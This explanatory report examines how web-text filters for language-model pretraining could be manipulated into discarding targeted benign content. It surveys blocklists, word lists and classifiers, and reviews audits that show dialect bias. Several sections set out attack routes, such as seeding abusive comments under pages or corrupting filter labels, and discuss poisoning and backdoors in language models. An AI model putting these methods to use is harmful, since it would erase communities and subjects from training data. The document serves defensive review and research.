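# Making toxicity and quality filters discard targeted benign content from AI training data

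## How web text is filtered before training, and what an attacker could gain from it

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from examples. The first and by far the largest set of examples is its *pretraining corpus*, which is mostly web text. Reflection AI, for instance, trained its open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Builders of open corpora mostly start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

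Much of the text a web crawler collects is useless or unwelcome for training, such as spam, menus, abuse, pornography, pages in the wrong language and duplicate articles. Developers therefore run automatic filters over the crawl and train on what remains. A *toxicity filter* removes text rated as hateful, obscene or sexual, and a *quality filter* removes text rated as badly written, uninformative or unlike some chosen reference text. Both filters rate text with a rule or a classifier, a small statistical model that gives each text a score. The *threshold* is the score beyond which the filter removes the text.

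Such filters also discard text that the developers would have wanted. Corpus builders and reviewers have reason to ask whether an outsider could cause this deliberately for a chosen subject, dialect or group. Researchers have separately documented that some filters remove minority dialects at high rates, that strangers can add text to pages they do not own, and that attackers have made older filters reject legitimate messages. No published work appears to demonstrate the complete attack on a pretraining corpus, so any judgement of the risk rests partly on inference.

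### From crawl to corpus

A crawler copies a web page as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. An extraction program then pulls out the plain text, dropping menus, layout and other boilerplate but often keeping reader comments, such as those below a clinic's article on managing childhood asthma. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) replaced the reader comments on archived Common Crawl pages with their own question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran an extractor also used to build Dolma 3, the open corpus that the Allen Institute for AI documented in *Olmo 3* (2025). The inserted comment survived extraction in 71.9% of cases. The article and the comment then form a single piece of plain text, with nothing to distinguish them for the later filters.

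Hand-written rules come next. In the Dolma 3 pipeline, they check the page's address against a *blocklist* (a list of words or web addresses whose presence causes removal), then check the document's length, word length, ratio of symbols to words and amount of repetition. Other rules look for common spam phrases. The pipeline removes the entire page if it fails any of these checks.

The next step is language identification. Dolma 3 uses fastText, a small, fast classifier, and keeps a page only if the classifier gives English a probability above 0.65. A further rule requires at least two stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "of". *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a Hindi corpus whose filtering ran two language identifiers in sequence and required a confidence of at least 0.69 from both.

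The Dolma 3 quality filter is another fastText classifier. Its threshold differs by topic, so a separate classifier must first decide whether the asthma page belongs under health. Developers usually train quality classifiers on stand-ins for quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value. According to the survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, the common tools for filtering toxicity are word rules and classifiers that work on short word sequences. In the Hindi pipeline, a large language model rated each page for educational quality and toxicity together.

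Deduplication removes copies. The Olmo 3 team grouped near-identical pages and kept the most recently crawled one from each group. Together, their deduplication steps cut 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Removing a duplicate loses little information, since another copy of the text stays in the corpus.

Pipelines order these steps differently. Wang and colleagues give the usual sequence as quality filtering, deduplication and toxicity filtering, while the Hindi pipeline deduplicates before it applies its learned filter. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a newer pipeline for Common Crawl, finds the core design of existing pipelines largely similar. *Curation Leaks* (2026), a study of privacy attacks on data selection, assumes that the adversary knows the selection algorithm, since developers often release or document it. An outsider can therefore learn a good deal about how the filters will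 treat a page without access to the developer's systems, though a commercial developer may keep its exact thresholds private.

Filtering removes most web pages before training. Of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues followed, 28.8% passed the heuristic rules, 40.4% of those passed the English filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter, leaving about 5.5%. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), an open corpus, started from 248.4 billion documents and had lost 90.5% of them by the end of the document quality filters.

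### Why developers filter, and why nobody reads the discards

Low-quality pages hamper training, so filtering them out usually improves the model even though it shrinks the data. Toxicity filters are instead meant to keep the model from producing abuse. Wang and colleagues adopt a definition of toxicity that is, roughly, language so rude or unreasonable that it might make someone leave a discussion. This definition covers tone, whatever the subject, so a heated thread under a medical article can fit it.

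Safety is a newer reason to filter training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) treats removing harmful material from pretraining data as a risk-management measure and cites several frontier developers who have publicly mentioned doing it. In its experiments with 6.9-billion-parameter models, the unwanted capability stayed suppressed under as many as 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to bring the capability back. Results like this give developers a reason to filter more strictly, and a stricter filter of the same accuracy will also discard more harmless text.

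Researchers already know about these harms. The survey cites a 2021 result by Gao in which aggressive filtering made models worse at a wide range of tasks, and two other studies in which detoxifying the data removed text in dialects and mentions of minority identities.

Developers accept such losses partly because they cannot inspect them all. The Olmo 3 pipeline started with 252.6 billion documents and dropped about 214 billion before deduplication. Looking at each dropped document for one second, without breaks, would take a person about 6,800 years. Curators can at best look at samples and totals.

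A targeted loss is easy to miss in the totals. Suppose 10,000 pages with comments cover some subject and survive filtering at the 5.5% rate, so the corpus keeps 550 of them. If someone caused half of those 550 to fail, the subject's removal rate would rise from 94.5% to 97.25%. Few people would question that change, yet the model would have half as much text on the subject to learn from.

### False removal and denial of data

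The asthma article is accurate and decently written, so it is a *benign document*, one that the curators would keep if they judged its main content correctly. If a stranger leaves an abusive comment beneath it and the extractor includes that comment in the text, the toxicity filter scores the article and comment together. If the score passes the threshold, the filter discards both. The removal of a benign document is called a *false removal*. Whether a single comment is enough to cause one depends on the filter's rule, since some rules count flagged words and others score the text overall.

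An outsider's comment caused a page's removal when *s(d)* ≤ *t* < *s(d + c)*, where *s(d)* is the page's toxicity score without the comment, *s(d + c)* is its score with the comment, and *t* is the threshold above which the filter removes a page. If *s(d)* was already above *t*, the removal may still be a mistake, but the comment did not cause it. The two cases look identical in a log of discarded pages, and a reviewer can distinguish them only by scoring the page again without the comment.

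The mechanism depends on the *decision unit*, the piece of text that a filter keeps or removes as a whole. This may be a site, a page, a sentence or a token, and in the Dolma 3 pipeline it is the page. A filter that worked sentence by sentence would drop an insult but could keep the advice on the same page.

Filters already remove valid pages because of text around the article, with no attacker involved. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-generated text, adopted the quality rules of Dolma, an older relative of Dolma 3, to prepare its data. The researchers had to relax them because footers and other boilerplate made the rules reject valid pages. One rule discards any document that loses more than half its lines in a cleaning step. It removed so many valid texts that the researchers stopped using it as a reason for removal.

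*Denial of data* means keeping benign text on a chosen subject, or in a chosen dialect, out of a training corpus. Losing one page on asthma hardly matters, but denial of data might show up in the *retention rate*, the share of a group of documents that survives filtering. For example, pages on asthma would survive noticeably less often than comparable pages on diabetes.

### Where denial of data sits among known attacks

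*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) uses a classification of attacks on learning systems that also applies to training-data filters. It has three axes. The first is the attacker's influence. In a *causative* attack, the attacker alters the data the classifier learns from, whereas in an *exploratory* attack, the attacker leaves the classifier unchanged, sends it crafted inputs and observes its decisions. The second is the kind of error. An *integrity* violation is a false negative, such as spam that reaches the inbox, and an *availability* violation is a false positive, such as a legitimate message sent to the spam folder. The third is the attack's aim. A *targeted* attack degrades the classifier on one type of message, and an *indiscriminate* attack makes it fail on a broad class.

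Denial of data is a targeted availability attack. Its place on the influence axis depends on the route.

| | Seeding flagged words into pages | Corrupting the filter's training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Exploratory: the filter stays the same | Causative: the filter learns a wrong rule |
| Error | Availability | Availability |
| Aim | Targeted, at pages that accept outside text | Targeted, at a subject or dialect |
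| Likely reach | Only the seeded pages | Any page that resembles the mislabelled examples |

The last row is inference, but it matters for a defender. An attacker who seeds pages has to reach each one separately and can't reach a site without a comment section. Corrupted labels would also affect pages that no outsider had touched. Nelson and colleagues focused on this causative kind of attack, using the open-source spam filter SpamBayes as their test case.

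Seeding is an exploratory attack on the filter but a causative attack on the language model, because it changes the model's training data. A classic exploratory attacker can see the filter's decisions, but a seeder cannot, since corpus builders do not report back on individual pages. However, an outsider can run a published filter privately, and Graf and colleagues assume their hypothetical attacker can do this.

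Papers on poisoning often use "availability" differently from the older sense, in which an availability attack makes a system wrongly reject legitimate input. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) uses the term for attacks that target the whole data distribution. Making a filter discard only pages about asthma would be an availability attack in the older sense but not in this one.

### The contrast with ordinary data poisoning

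In most work on data poisoning, the attacker wants to get text into the training data. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, defines poisoning as deliberately inserting malicious data into a training set. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) sorts poisoning by its effect on the model: more errors overall, errors on chosen inputs, or a backdoor, which is a hidden pattern that triggers the behaviour the attacker wants. The developer's filter hinders these attacks, but an attacker who seeks denial of data uses it to remove benign text. A stricter filter, the obvious defence against poisoning, may therefore make denial easier.

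Denial of data also presumably takes more work than poisoning, because it has to remove a large part of everything written on a subject. Graf and colleagues cite a finding by Souly and others that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model or the corpus. But a later audit can find poisoned documents in the corpus, while the evidence of a successful denial is only in the discarded data, if the developer kept it.

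Inserting data and denying data can serve the same end. Among the aims that Graf and her co-authors consider is a model that answers certain phrases with nonsense, so that users get nothing useful on those topics. This attack inserts data, but its effect is close to what denial of data would achieve. A smaller line of research studies attacks that omit data. In *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (2021), the attacker only omits chosen training samples, aiming to make the model misclassify one target while staying accurate elsewhere. That attacker controls the training set, whereas a stranger on the web would have to get the developer's own filter to omit the samples.

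### What published threat lists cover

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, classes poisoning as an integrity attack in its entry *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. In one of the entry's example scenarios, toxic data reaches the model "without proper filtering", and in another, inadequate filtering lets an attacker insert misleading data. The countermeasures include using anomaly detection to filter out adversarial data, but the entry doesn't mention filters that remove too much. A team could follow it and strengthen its filters without ever checking what they wrongly discard.

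SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that data and model poisoning is still on the list in the new edition, which OWASP (2026) published on August 3, 2026. The new edition has updated rankings and wider threat coverage, so the 2025 wording may not carry over. The introduction to a separate OWASP guide, *Development-time threats*, names data leaks, data poisoning, leaks of intellectual property and supply-chain attacks, but not the loss of good data to the developer's own filter.

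*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) classifies data removal, which it calls "training data reduction", as one of five kinds of poisoning, alongside label flipping, backdoors, semantic contamination and style manipulation. Its example is a shared project to improve a legal model, in which one participant withholds every document about a particular statute. The model would then probably contain less knowledge of that area, make more errors there and answer "I don't know" more often. The paper describes the attacker as usually an insider or a supplier with some control over collection or curation. This account correctly describes the harm from denial of data but omits how an outsider could cause it.

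### Who might want it

The motives are hypothetical, and some have more support than others. A state might want future models to know little about a persecuted minority or a past atrocity, but this is conjecture. Commercial rivals appear often in this literature, though in invented cases. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants competing bids to land in the spam folder, and one of OWASP's scenarios has a competitor who plants falsified documents. Neither case involves keeping a rival's product pages out of a corpus, but that would be a small extension of both.

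A campaign against a group might target pages where the group's members write about their own lives. Harassing comments could, in principle, push those pages over a toxicity threshold even if the harassers had no interest in AI, so a fall in retention for one community's pages would not by itself prove that anyone planned it.

Authors who want to keep their own work out of training have the best-supported motive. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) describes a setting in which a data owner alters the data so that nobody can use it to train a model, but it gives no actual case. The alteration there is meant to spoil training rather than trigger a filter. An author who instead got their own work filtered out would need no access to anyone else's site, and a corpus builder who saw only the retention rate could not tell this from an attack.

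## Listing the removal rules and what triggers each one

Corpus builders use different rules, so an abusive comment under the asthma article could get the whole page removed from one corpus and have no effect in another. For each rule, a reviewer needs to know the decision unit, the trigger (the feature that causes a removal) and, if the rule relies on a classifier, the threshold. Most published rules check the page's web address, count words from a list, or run a classifier for toxicity or quality. A few developers have also tried classifiers that detect dangerous technical knowledge.

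### Web-address blocklists

The simplest rule drops a page if its address matches a blocklist, regardless of the page's text. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, report that the makers of FineWeb, an open web corpus from Hugging Face, and of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 3 used blocklists such as the UT1 list.

*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes UT1 as a collection of themed lists, such as adult sites, gambling and blogs, that is usually used to control internet access in schools. Its maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week with entries from both people and automated searches. The adult section held about 3.7 million entries. Some entries cover a whole domain and others a single address, so filtering can apply to a site or a page.

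A stranger's comment cannot trigger this rule, but a wrong entry can remove many harmless pages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that filtering for RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the Falcon models, started with a combined blocklist of about 4.6 million addresses. The list matched 6.04 million of 832 million sampled pages, or 0.73%. Manual inspection of every entry with more than 4,000 matches found harmless pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms among them. Fewer than 100 domains were listed by mistake, but they accounted for a significant share of everything the list removed. This check would have missed a wrongly listed site with a few hundred pages, so it protects large sites better than small ones.

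The UT1 adult list also covers some platforms that host user posts, including several social networks. Some users' posts could therefore put a platform on the list, and the filter would then remove everyone else's pages too.

### Word lists

The strictest word rule comes from C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) explains that C4 leaves out any page containing a word from a public list of "bad" words. The list was created to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete, where a match removes only one suggestion. In C4, a match removes the whole page, regardless of the page's length or the word's meaning in context.

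Long pages have more chances to contain a listed word, which may explain why the rule removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. Without the rule, C4 would have had 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, and with it C4 has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. Removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and surviving pages about 430. Length may not be the whole explanation, since some kinds of sexual writing may also run long. The same researchers' audit also found that the losses were uneven across dialects and subjects.

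Other C4 rules drop individual lines that have fewer than three words or lack closing punctuation. The order of the steps can matter, because a line rule may remove a comment before the word rule runs.

*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes a milder rule, used on the training data of the BLOOM model. It discarded a page if flagged words made up too large a share of the page's words. The target was pornographic spam, meaning pages stuffed with search keywords. Native speakers edited the word list for each language and were told to keep only words that people systematically use in a sexual context and to remove every word for race or sexual orientation. A page about same-sex marriage would thus gain no flagged words from its subject alone. *IndicLLMSuite* (2024), which covers Indian languages, has a similar ratio rule for "not safe for work" (NSFW) words, meaning sexual and other explicit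 terms.

*Olmo 3* reports that the Dolma 3 team dropped a digital PDF if spam or search-marketing keywords made up more than 0.4% of its words. PDFs rarely have comment sections, so strangers have little chance to add words to them.

Both kinds of word rule apply regardless of a word's meaning. Arnett and her co-authors found one commonly listed word many times in a set of historical newspapers, where it always referred to female dogs or other animals.

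### Toxicity classifiers

A classifier can use more of the context than a word list does. According to Arnett and colleagues, the builders of Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, trained fastText classifiers with the labels "hate" and "NSFW". A curator can apply a classifier to a page, a paragraph or a sentence. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran a fastText classifier used for Dolma on single sentences from Common Crawl and counted how many it marked as hate speech.

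The fastText classifier flagged 2,649 of the same sentences, and profanity-check, an open-source tool, flagged 2,155. Perspective API, a Google service that rates comments, flagged only 459 at a threshold of 0.8. Profanity-check flagged 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged, so a curator who tests a corpus against one of these tools learns little about what another would remove.

Text that isn't abusive can trigger a toxicity filter. Arnett and colleagues tried an existing web-trained classifier on old public-domain texts and found that it gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters. It also seemed oversensitive to words that often occur in violent content but are harmless in many contexts, such as "army" and "fear".

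An earlier method, from Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used a language model as the classifier. They wrote short statements of the views they wanted to remove, added each one after the opening text of a page, and measured the probability the model assigned to it. If any statement's score passed the threshold, they discarded the whole page. Their chosen threshold removed 3.7% of the corpus. The opening text and statement together could have at most 384 tokens, so the method ignored most of a long page, and a comment at the bottom of a long article would not have affected the decision.

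Developers can also label or rewrite high-scoring text instead of removing it. For its PaLM 2 model, Google used Perspective scores to label part of the data with special control tokens. Arnett's team proposed keeping mildly toxic texts with a content warning and rewriting the worst ones. With either approach, a benign page with a bad score would remain in the corpus in some form.

### Quality rules and classifiers

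Quality filters work the other way round, removing a page when its score is too low. For this step, the Dolma team used hand-written rules instead of classifiers. *Dolma* (2024) reports experiments in which they trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on differently filtered web text. One C4 rule, which removes paragraphs that do not end in punctuation, did better alone than either the full C4 set or the full set from DeepMind's Gopher model. The team kept that rule along with all the Gopher rules. They also found that these rules did not change the proportions of more and less Wikipedia-like pages. Passing one kind of quality filter is therefore a poor predictor of passing another.

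More recent open pipelines also use classifiers trained on reference text. DCLM, a project for comparing training-data recipes, took its examples of good text from OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and ELI5, a set of plain explanations from a Reddit forum. For Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 team added two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. Ordinary web pages served as the examples of bad text. These filters therefore discard pages that don't sufficiently resemble helpful answers and explanations. A patient's accurate, well-written account of living with asthma could still score poorly, though the developers did not test that case.

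A filter's threshold determines how much text it keeps, but the amount is hard to infer from the number alone. To select high-quality web pages, the OLMo 2 team used the DCLM classifier with a threshold of about 0.033, which kept 65.6% of the text, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). They also tried the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates educational quality from 0 to 5. A cutoff of 3 kept 5.8% of documents, while a cutoff of 2 kept 20.3%, or 3.5 times as many.

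Dolma 3's quality cutoff varies by topic. The team sorted web pages into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. They then used experiments with small models to decide how much text they wanted from each topic, and chose the tiers to match. The score a page on asthma needs therefore depends on how other health pages score and how much health text the team wants. If the topic classifier mislabeled the page, it would be ranked against pages on a different topic.

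The score also affects how often the remaining pages appear in the training data. Developers can repeat the best pages, and the Dolma 3 team allowed up to seven copies. In their illustration of the method, the bottom 40% of a topic drops out and the top 5% appears seven times. An outsider who lowered a page's score could therefore reduce its number of copies without removing it, and a count of surviving pages would not show this. About 3.15 billion of the 9.67 billion web documents left after deduplication contributed to the final training mixture.

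The *Beam Model Technical Report* measures how much technical text standard quality rules would discard. Reflection's researchers separated mathematics, code and STEM (science and engineering) pages from general English and wrote different rules for each. They then applied the standard hand-written rules to the technical web pages they had kept. Those rules would have discarded 80–88% of the tokens in each technical field, or about 1.8 trillion tokens in total. The report does not identify which rules caused the loss, but formulas and code probably fail checks on symbols and word length.

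Reflection also compared quality classifiers on a small, hand-picked test set that included well-written pages on taboo subjects. It measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random good page above a random bad one, so 0.5 is chance. FineWeb-Edu scored 0.52, DCLM 0.65 and Reflection's own classifier 0.91. Reflection chose the test set and the definition of quality, which favours its classifier. Even so, the result suggests that widely used classifiers can do little better than chance at telling good writing on a taboo subject from bad writing.

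Reflection filtered code pages in two stages. The first used hand-written rules alone, which removed 17.9% of the code tokens left after deduplication. The second applied its hand-written conditions only to pages that also had a low quality score, so a stray feature was not enough to remove an otherwise good page.

Quality filters are also poor at finding abuse, so an insult that would trigger a toxicity filter may pass a quality filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier built one classifier that favoured text like Wikipedia and another that favoured pages Reddit users had linked to. The first kept about nine in ten of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful, and the second kept 69.3%.

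### Harmfulness classifiers

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The researchers gave every document a harmfulness score and removed those above a threshold. They then trained one model from scratch on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. The filter kept or removed whole documents, much as in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered out biology-related material.

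The team tested several ways to score documents, including a fastText classifier and a simple measure of how densely a document mentions certain names. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on their labelled test documents but was too expensive to run on the full corpus, so they used a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples. The smaller model's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 0.94, against 0.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

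A lower threshold removes more dangerous text but also more ordinary chemistry and biology, and over-aggressive filtering did the most damage in natural science. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since random guessing gives 25%, the model's advantage over chance shrank by about a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. The researchers found no significant drop in their tests of general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, prose and code.

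Those tests are broad, so they could miss a gap in one narrow subject. The researchers also took the filtered data from a larger pool so that both datasets had the same number of examples. That makes the comparison fair, but other text replaces whatever the filter removes, so the total doesn't show a loss.

A high score on a test set did not guarantee good filtering either. When the team used the small classifier and a prompted classifier in sequence, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones used to evaluate the classifiers. Ordinary abusive language would probably not raise a document's score for weapons knowledge. The experiment did not measure whether a short passage on weapons could cause the filter to remove a long and harmless document.

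### What current developers use and disclose

Dolma 3 is the best documented of the current large pipelines. Its web steps include some sentence-level rules, but the main description lists no separate hate or obscenity classifier. It does mention a blocklist for adult and spam sites, and "Adult Content" is one of the 24 topics. An abusive comment would have to count against the page through the page rules or the quality score, which is less direct than a toxicity threshold.

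By contrast, the Hindi pipeline in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* does rate pages for toxicity. Open pipelines therefore handle toxic text in different ways, and a finding about one may not apply to the others.

Commercial developers disclose less. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the filtering methods into eight types. They found no mention of a method for ten models, including Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Other reports contained only a general sentence, such as the statement in Google's Gemini report about filtering "to remove harmful content based on our policies". The two researchers see a trend towards vaguer documentation, with Dolma among the exceptions.

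Even published reports can be hard to interpret. Arnett and colleagues describe the Llama 3 data as filtered by address blocklists, while Stranisci and Hardmeier say its developers detected toxic content without removing it and used the information later. Both could be true of different steps, but a reviewer can't tell from these summaries.

The open-weight model Beam has the same gap in 2026. Reflection reports how many tokens each quality step removed, but says only that it filtered harmful content and personal information during pretraining. Anthropic's study describes a harmfulness filter in more detail, but as an experiment rather than the recipe for a released model.

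### Sources that bypass the web filters

Developers often add trusted collections separately, without applying the rules for crawled pages. Dolma 3 includes Wikipedia and Wikibooks from the older Dolma corpus, with only documents of 25 words or fewer removed. These were mostly templates and pages with processing errors. Its scientific papers from arXiv and its educational code also came from ready-made collections, which have their own selection rules.

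Wikipedia articles thus give only a little protection against denial of data. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 2.51 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the Dolma 3 mixture, and the copy dates from March 2023. They would preserve basic facts about asthma, but hardly any first-person writing by patients, local news or text in a minority dialect, and nothing about events after that date.

The Dolma 3 PDFs, which make up 13.6% of the mixture, go through separate checks. Besides applying the spam-keyword rule, the team removed documents that were more than 30% tables or 20% numbers. They also used language models to find personal information, giving them only the first page and then the first 5,000 characters. These rules also make errors, but a web comment cannot trigger them.

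### One page under different rules

Suppose the asthma article has 1,000 words and a toxicity score of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A 40-word comment below it scores 0.95 and contains two listed words. The extractor joins the two into a single text of 1,040 words. The table gives the main kinds of rule and the comment's likely effect under each.

| Rule | Decision unit | Trigger | Used for | Effect of the comment |
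|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Site or single address | A listed address | FineWeb, Llama 3 | None |
| Any listed word | Page | One match | C4 | Page removed |
| Ratio of listed words | Page | A ratio above the cutoff | ROOTS | Page kept, if the cutoff is 1% |
| Hate and NSFW classifiers | Whatever text the pipeline scores | A score above the threshold | Dolma | Depends on how the pipeline scores the page |
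| Quality classifier | Page | A score too low, with a cutoff for each topic in Dolma 3 | DCLM, Dolma 3 | Unknown without a test |
| Harmfulness classifier | Document | A score above the threshold | Anthropic's 2025 experiment | Probably none, if the comment is ordinary abuse |

Under the ratio rule, two listed words in 1,040 make 0.2%, well below 1%. For a toxicity classifier, the simplest assumption is that the page's score is the average of its parts, weighted by length:

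(1,000 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.95) / 1,040 ≈ 0.08

A threshold of 0.5 would keep the page. If the pipeline instead scored each passage separately and removed the page when its worst passage exceeded the threshold, the page would score 0.95 and be removed. If the pipeline removed only the sentences above the threshold, it would remove the comment and keep the article.

Page length changes some of these results. If the article had only 100 words, the two listed words would make up 1.4% of the text and the ratio rule would remove it. The average would rise to about 0.31, still below 0.5. A ratio rule is thus more likely to remove short pages, while the any-word rule is more likely to remove long ones because they contain more words that could match.

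A fastText classifier combines numerical representations of all the words on a page into one score rather than averaging the scores of passages, so a few words with strong associations can count for more than their share of the text. Larger neural classifiers accept a limited amount of text at once, so their users have to shorten long pages, or split them and decide how to combine the scores. To measure the comment's effect, a reviewer has to score the same page with and without it, using the filter's actual settings.

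In the nearest published measurement, 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed all the Dolma 3 filters, compared with 5.5% after Graf and colleagues replaced the comments with their own. They do not consider the difference significant, and they were trying to get text into the corpus, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of comments written to make a page fail.

How exposed a page is depends on two properties of the removal rule. The first is how much text the rule removes at once. A wrong entry in an address blocklist can remove a site with thousands of pages, while a sentence-level rule removes a line or two, and a token-level rule would remove even less. The second is whether one passage can decide the outcome. It can under C4's any-word rule and under a rule that scores a page by its worst passage. A ratio or an average dilutes the passage, and a filter that processes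 only the opening of a page may never score it. The risk from a stranger's comment is highest where a single passage can remove a whole page, and a reviewer who knows the rules can find those steps before running any test.

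## Measuring what the filters remove when nobody is attacking

A filter's rules show which steps could remove a whole page because of one passage. To learn which pages it removes in practice, someone has to run it on ordinary web text and examine the discards. Several research teams have done this, though none was looking for an attack. Their results show how much the filters normally remove from different groups of pages. A reviewer needs that baseline to recognise an extra loss that someone has caused on purpose.

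### How an audit compares retention rates

An audit starts with the text as it stands just before the filter. The auditor runs the filter, saves both the kept and the removed documents, and labels every document in both piles, for example by topic, by the identities it mentions or by dialect. The retention rate of a group *g* is then

*R(g)* = kept(*g*) / (kept(*g*) + removed(*g*))

and the auditor compares it with the rate for another group or for the whole corpus.

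Measuring what the filters removed requires the discarded pages as well as the finished corpus. Dodge and colleagues estimated where C4's pages were hosted and found that Nigeria had 0.03% as many as the United States, despite its tens of millions of English speakers. The filters may have caused part of that gap, but the crawler may have missed Nigerian pages, or Nigerian sites may often be hosted abroad. Only the discarded pages could separate these causes, and few developers release them. For C4, Dodge and colleagues published three versions: one filtered only by language, one with every filter except the word list, and the final corpus. Comparing the last two shows what the word list alone removed.

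An audit of one filtering step does not count the pages that earlier steps removed. C4 keeps a page only if a language identifier gives it a probability of at least 0.99 of being English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) cites research by Blodgett and O'Connor in which widely used identifiers were more likely to misclassify African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use, as non-English. C4's identifier had probably removed some AAE pages before the word list ran, and a comparison of the versions with and without the list would miss them.

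### What C4's word list removed

Dodge and colleagues labelled dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets, the tweets' locations, and census data on race and ethnicity. The model gives each text a probability for each of four categories: African American, Hispanic-aligned, White-aligned and "other" English. The team assigned each page to its most probable category.

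The word list, which drops a page for a single match, removed 42% of the AAE pages, 32% of the Hispanic-aligned pages, 6.2% of the White-aligned pages and 7.2% of the rest. An AAE page was thus almost seven times as likely to be removed as a White-aligned page. The gap in retention looks smaller, with 58% of AAE pages kept against 93.8% of White-aligned pages, but it is closer to what matters for denial of data because a model learns from the pages that remain. AAE was scarce in any case, at 0.07% of the documents in the final corpus, compared with 97.8% for White-aligned English.

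The list itself is part of the explanation. It includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and it can't take account of who is speaking. Research that Dodge and colleagues cite found that people consider the word less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one.

The team took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Sixteen clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the other clusters consisted of hate speech, so not all of the remaining 69% were false removals. But others covered science and medicine, law and politics, religion, gaming and infant care. An article on asthma would belong with the medical pages, a subject from which the list was already removing pages.

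The team also searched for 22 patterns that mention a gender, sexual orientation, race or religion, and measured how strongly each went together with removal. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, amounts to

PMI = log [ *P*(removed | mention) / *P*(removed) ]

so a value above zero means that the list removed pages with that mention more often than the average page. Mentions of sexual orientation had higher values than mentions of race or ethnicity.

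A high removal rate alone does not show that the removals were mistakes, so Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage and dating. The rest were the kind of page the list was meant to catch. Each percentage is based on at most 50 documents, so the sampling error is more than 11 points either way. The researchers still recommend against using word lists to filter web text.

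### A recount, and a check of the dialect labels

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for AAE, which they call African American Language, in 12 open pretraining corpora. For C4 they counted 447,032 AAE documents without the word list and 280,604 with it. The loss is

(447,032 − 280,604) / 447,032 ≈ 37%

while the corpus as a whole lost 7.6%. The list therefore removed AAE documents at about five times the overall rate. The figure is near the earlier 42%, but the two are not independent. Both teams used the same corpus, the same list and the same dialect model, so an error in the model would affect both.

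That model was trained on tweets, but C4 consists of web pages. Deas and colleagues tested it by asking three AAE speakers, all with a background in linguistics or computational linguistics, to judge a sample of the texts it had flagged in C4. The three speakers judged 1,054 texts across the study.

| Probability of AAE, according to the model | C4 documents in this range | Share in which the judges found AAE features |
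|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

The model did worst where it was most confident. Many of the wrongly flagged documents were lists of search terms and rap artists' names, which contain words typical of AAE but none of its grammar. Weighting each range by its size gives an average of about 42%. The five ranges hold only about 60,000 documents, at most roughly a fifth of the 280,604. The judges saw none of the remaining documents, which counted as AAE because it was the most likely of four options, even though its probability was below one half.

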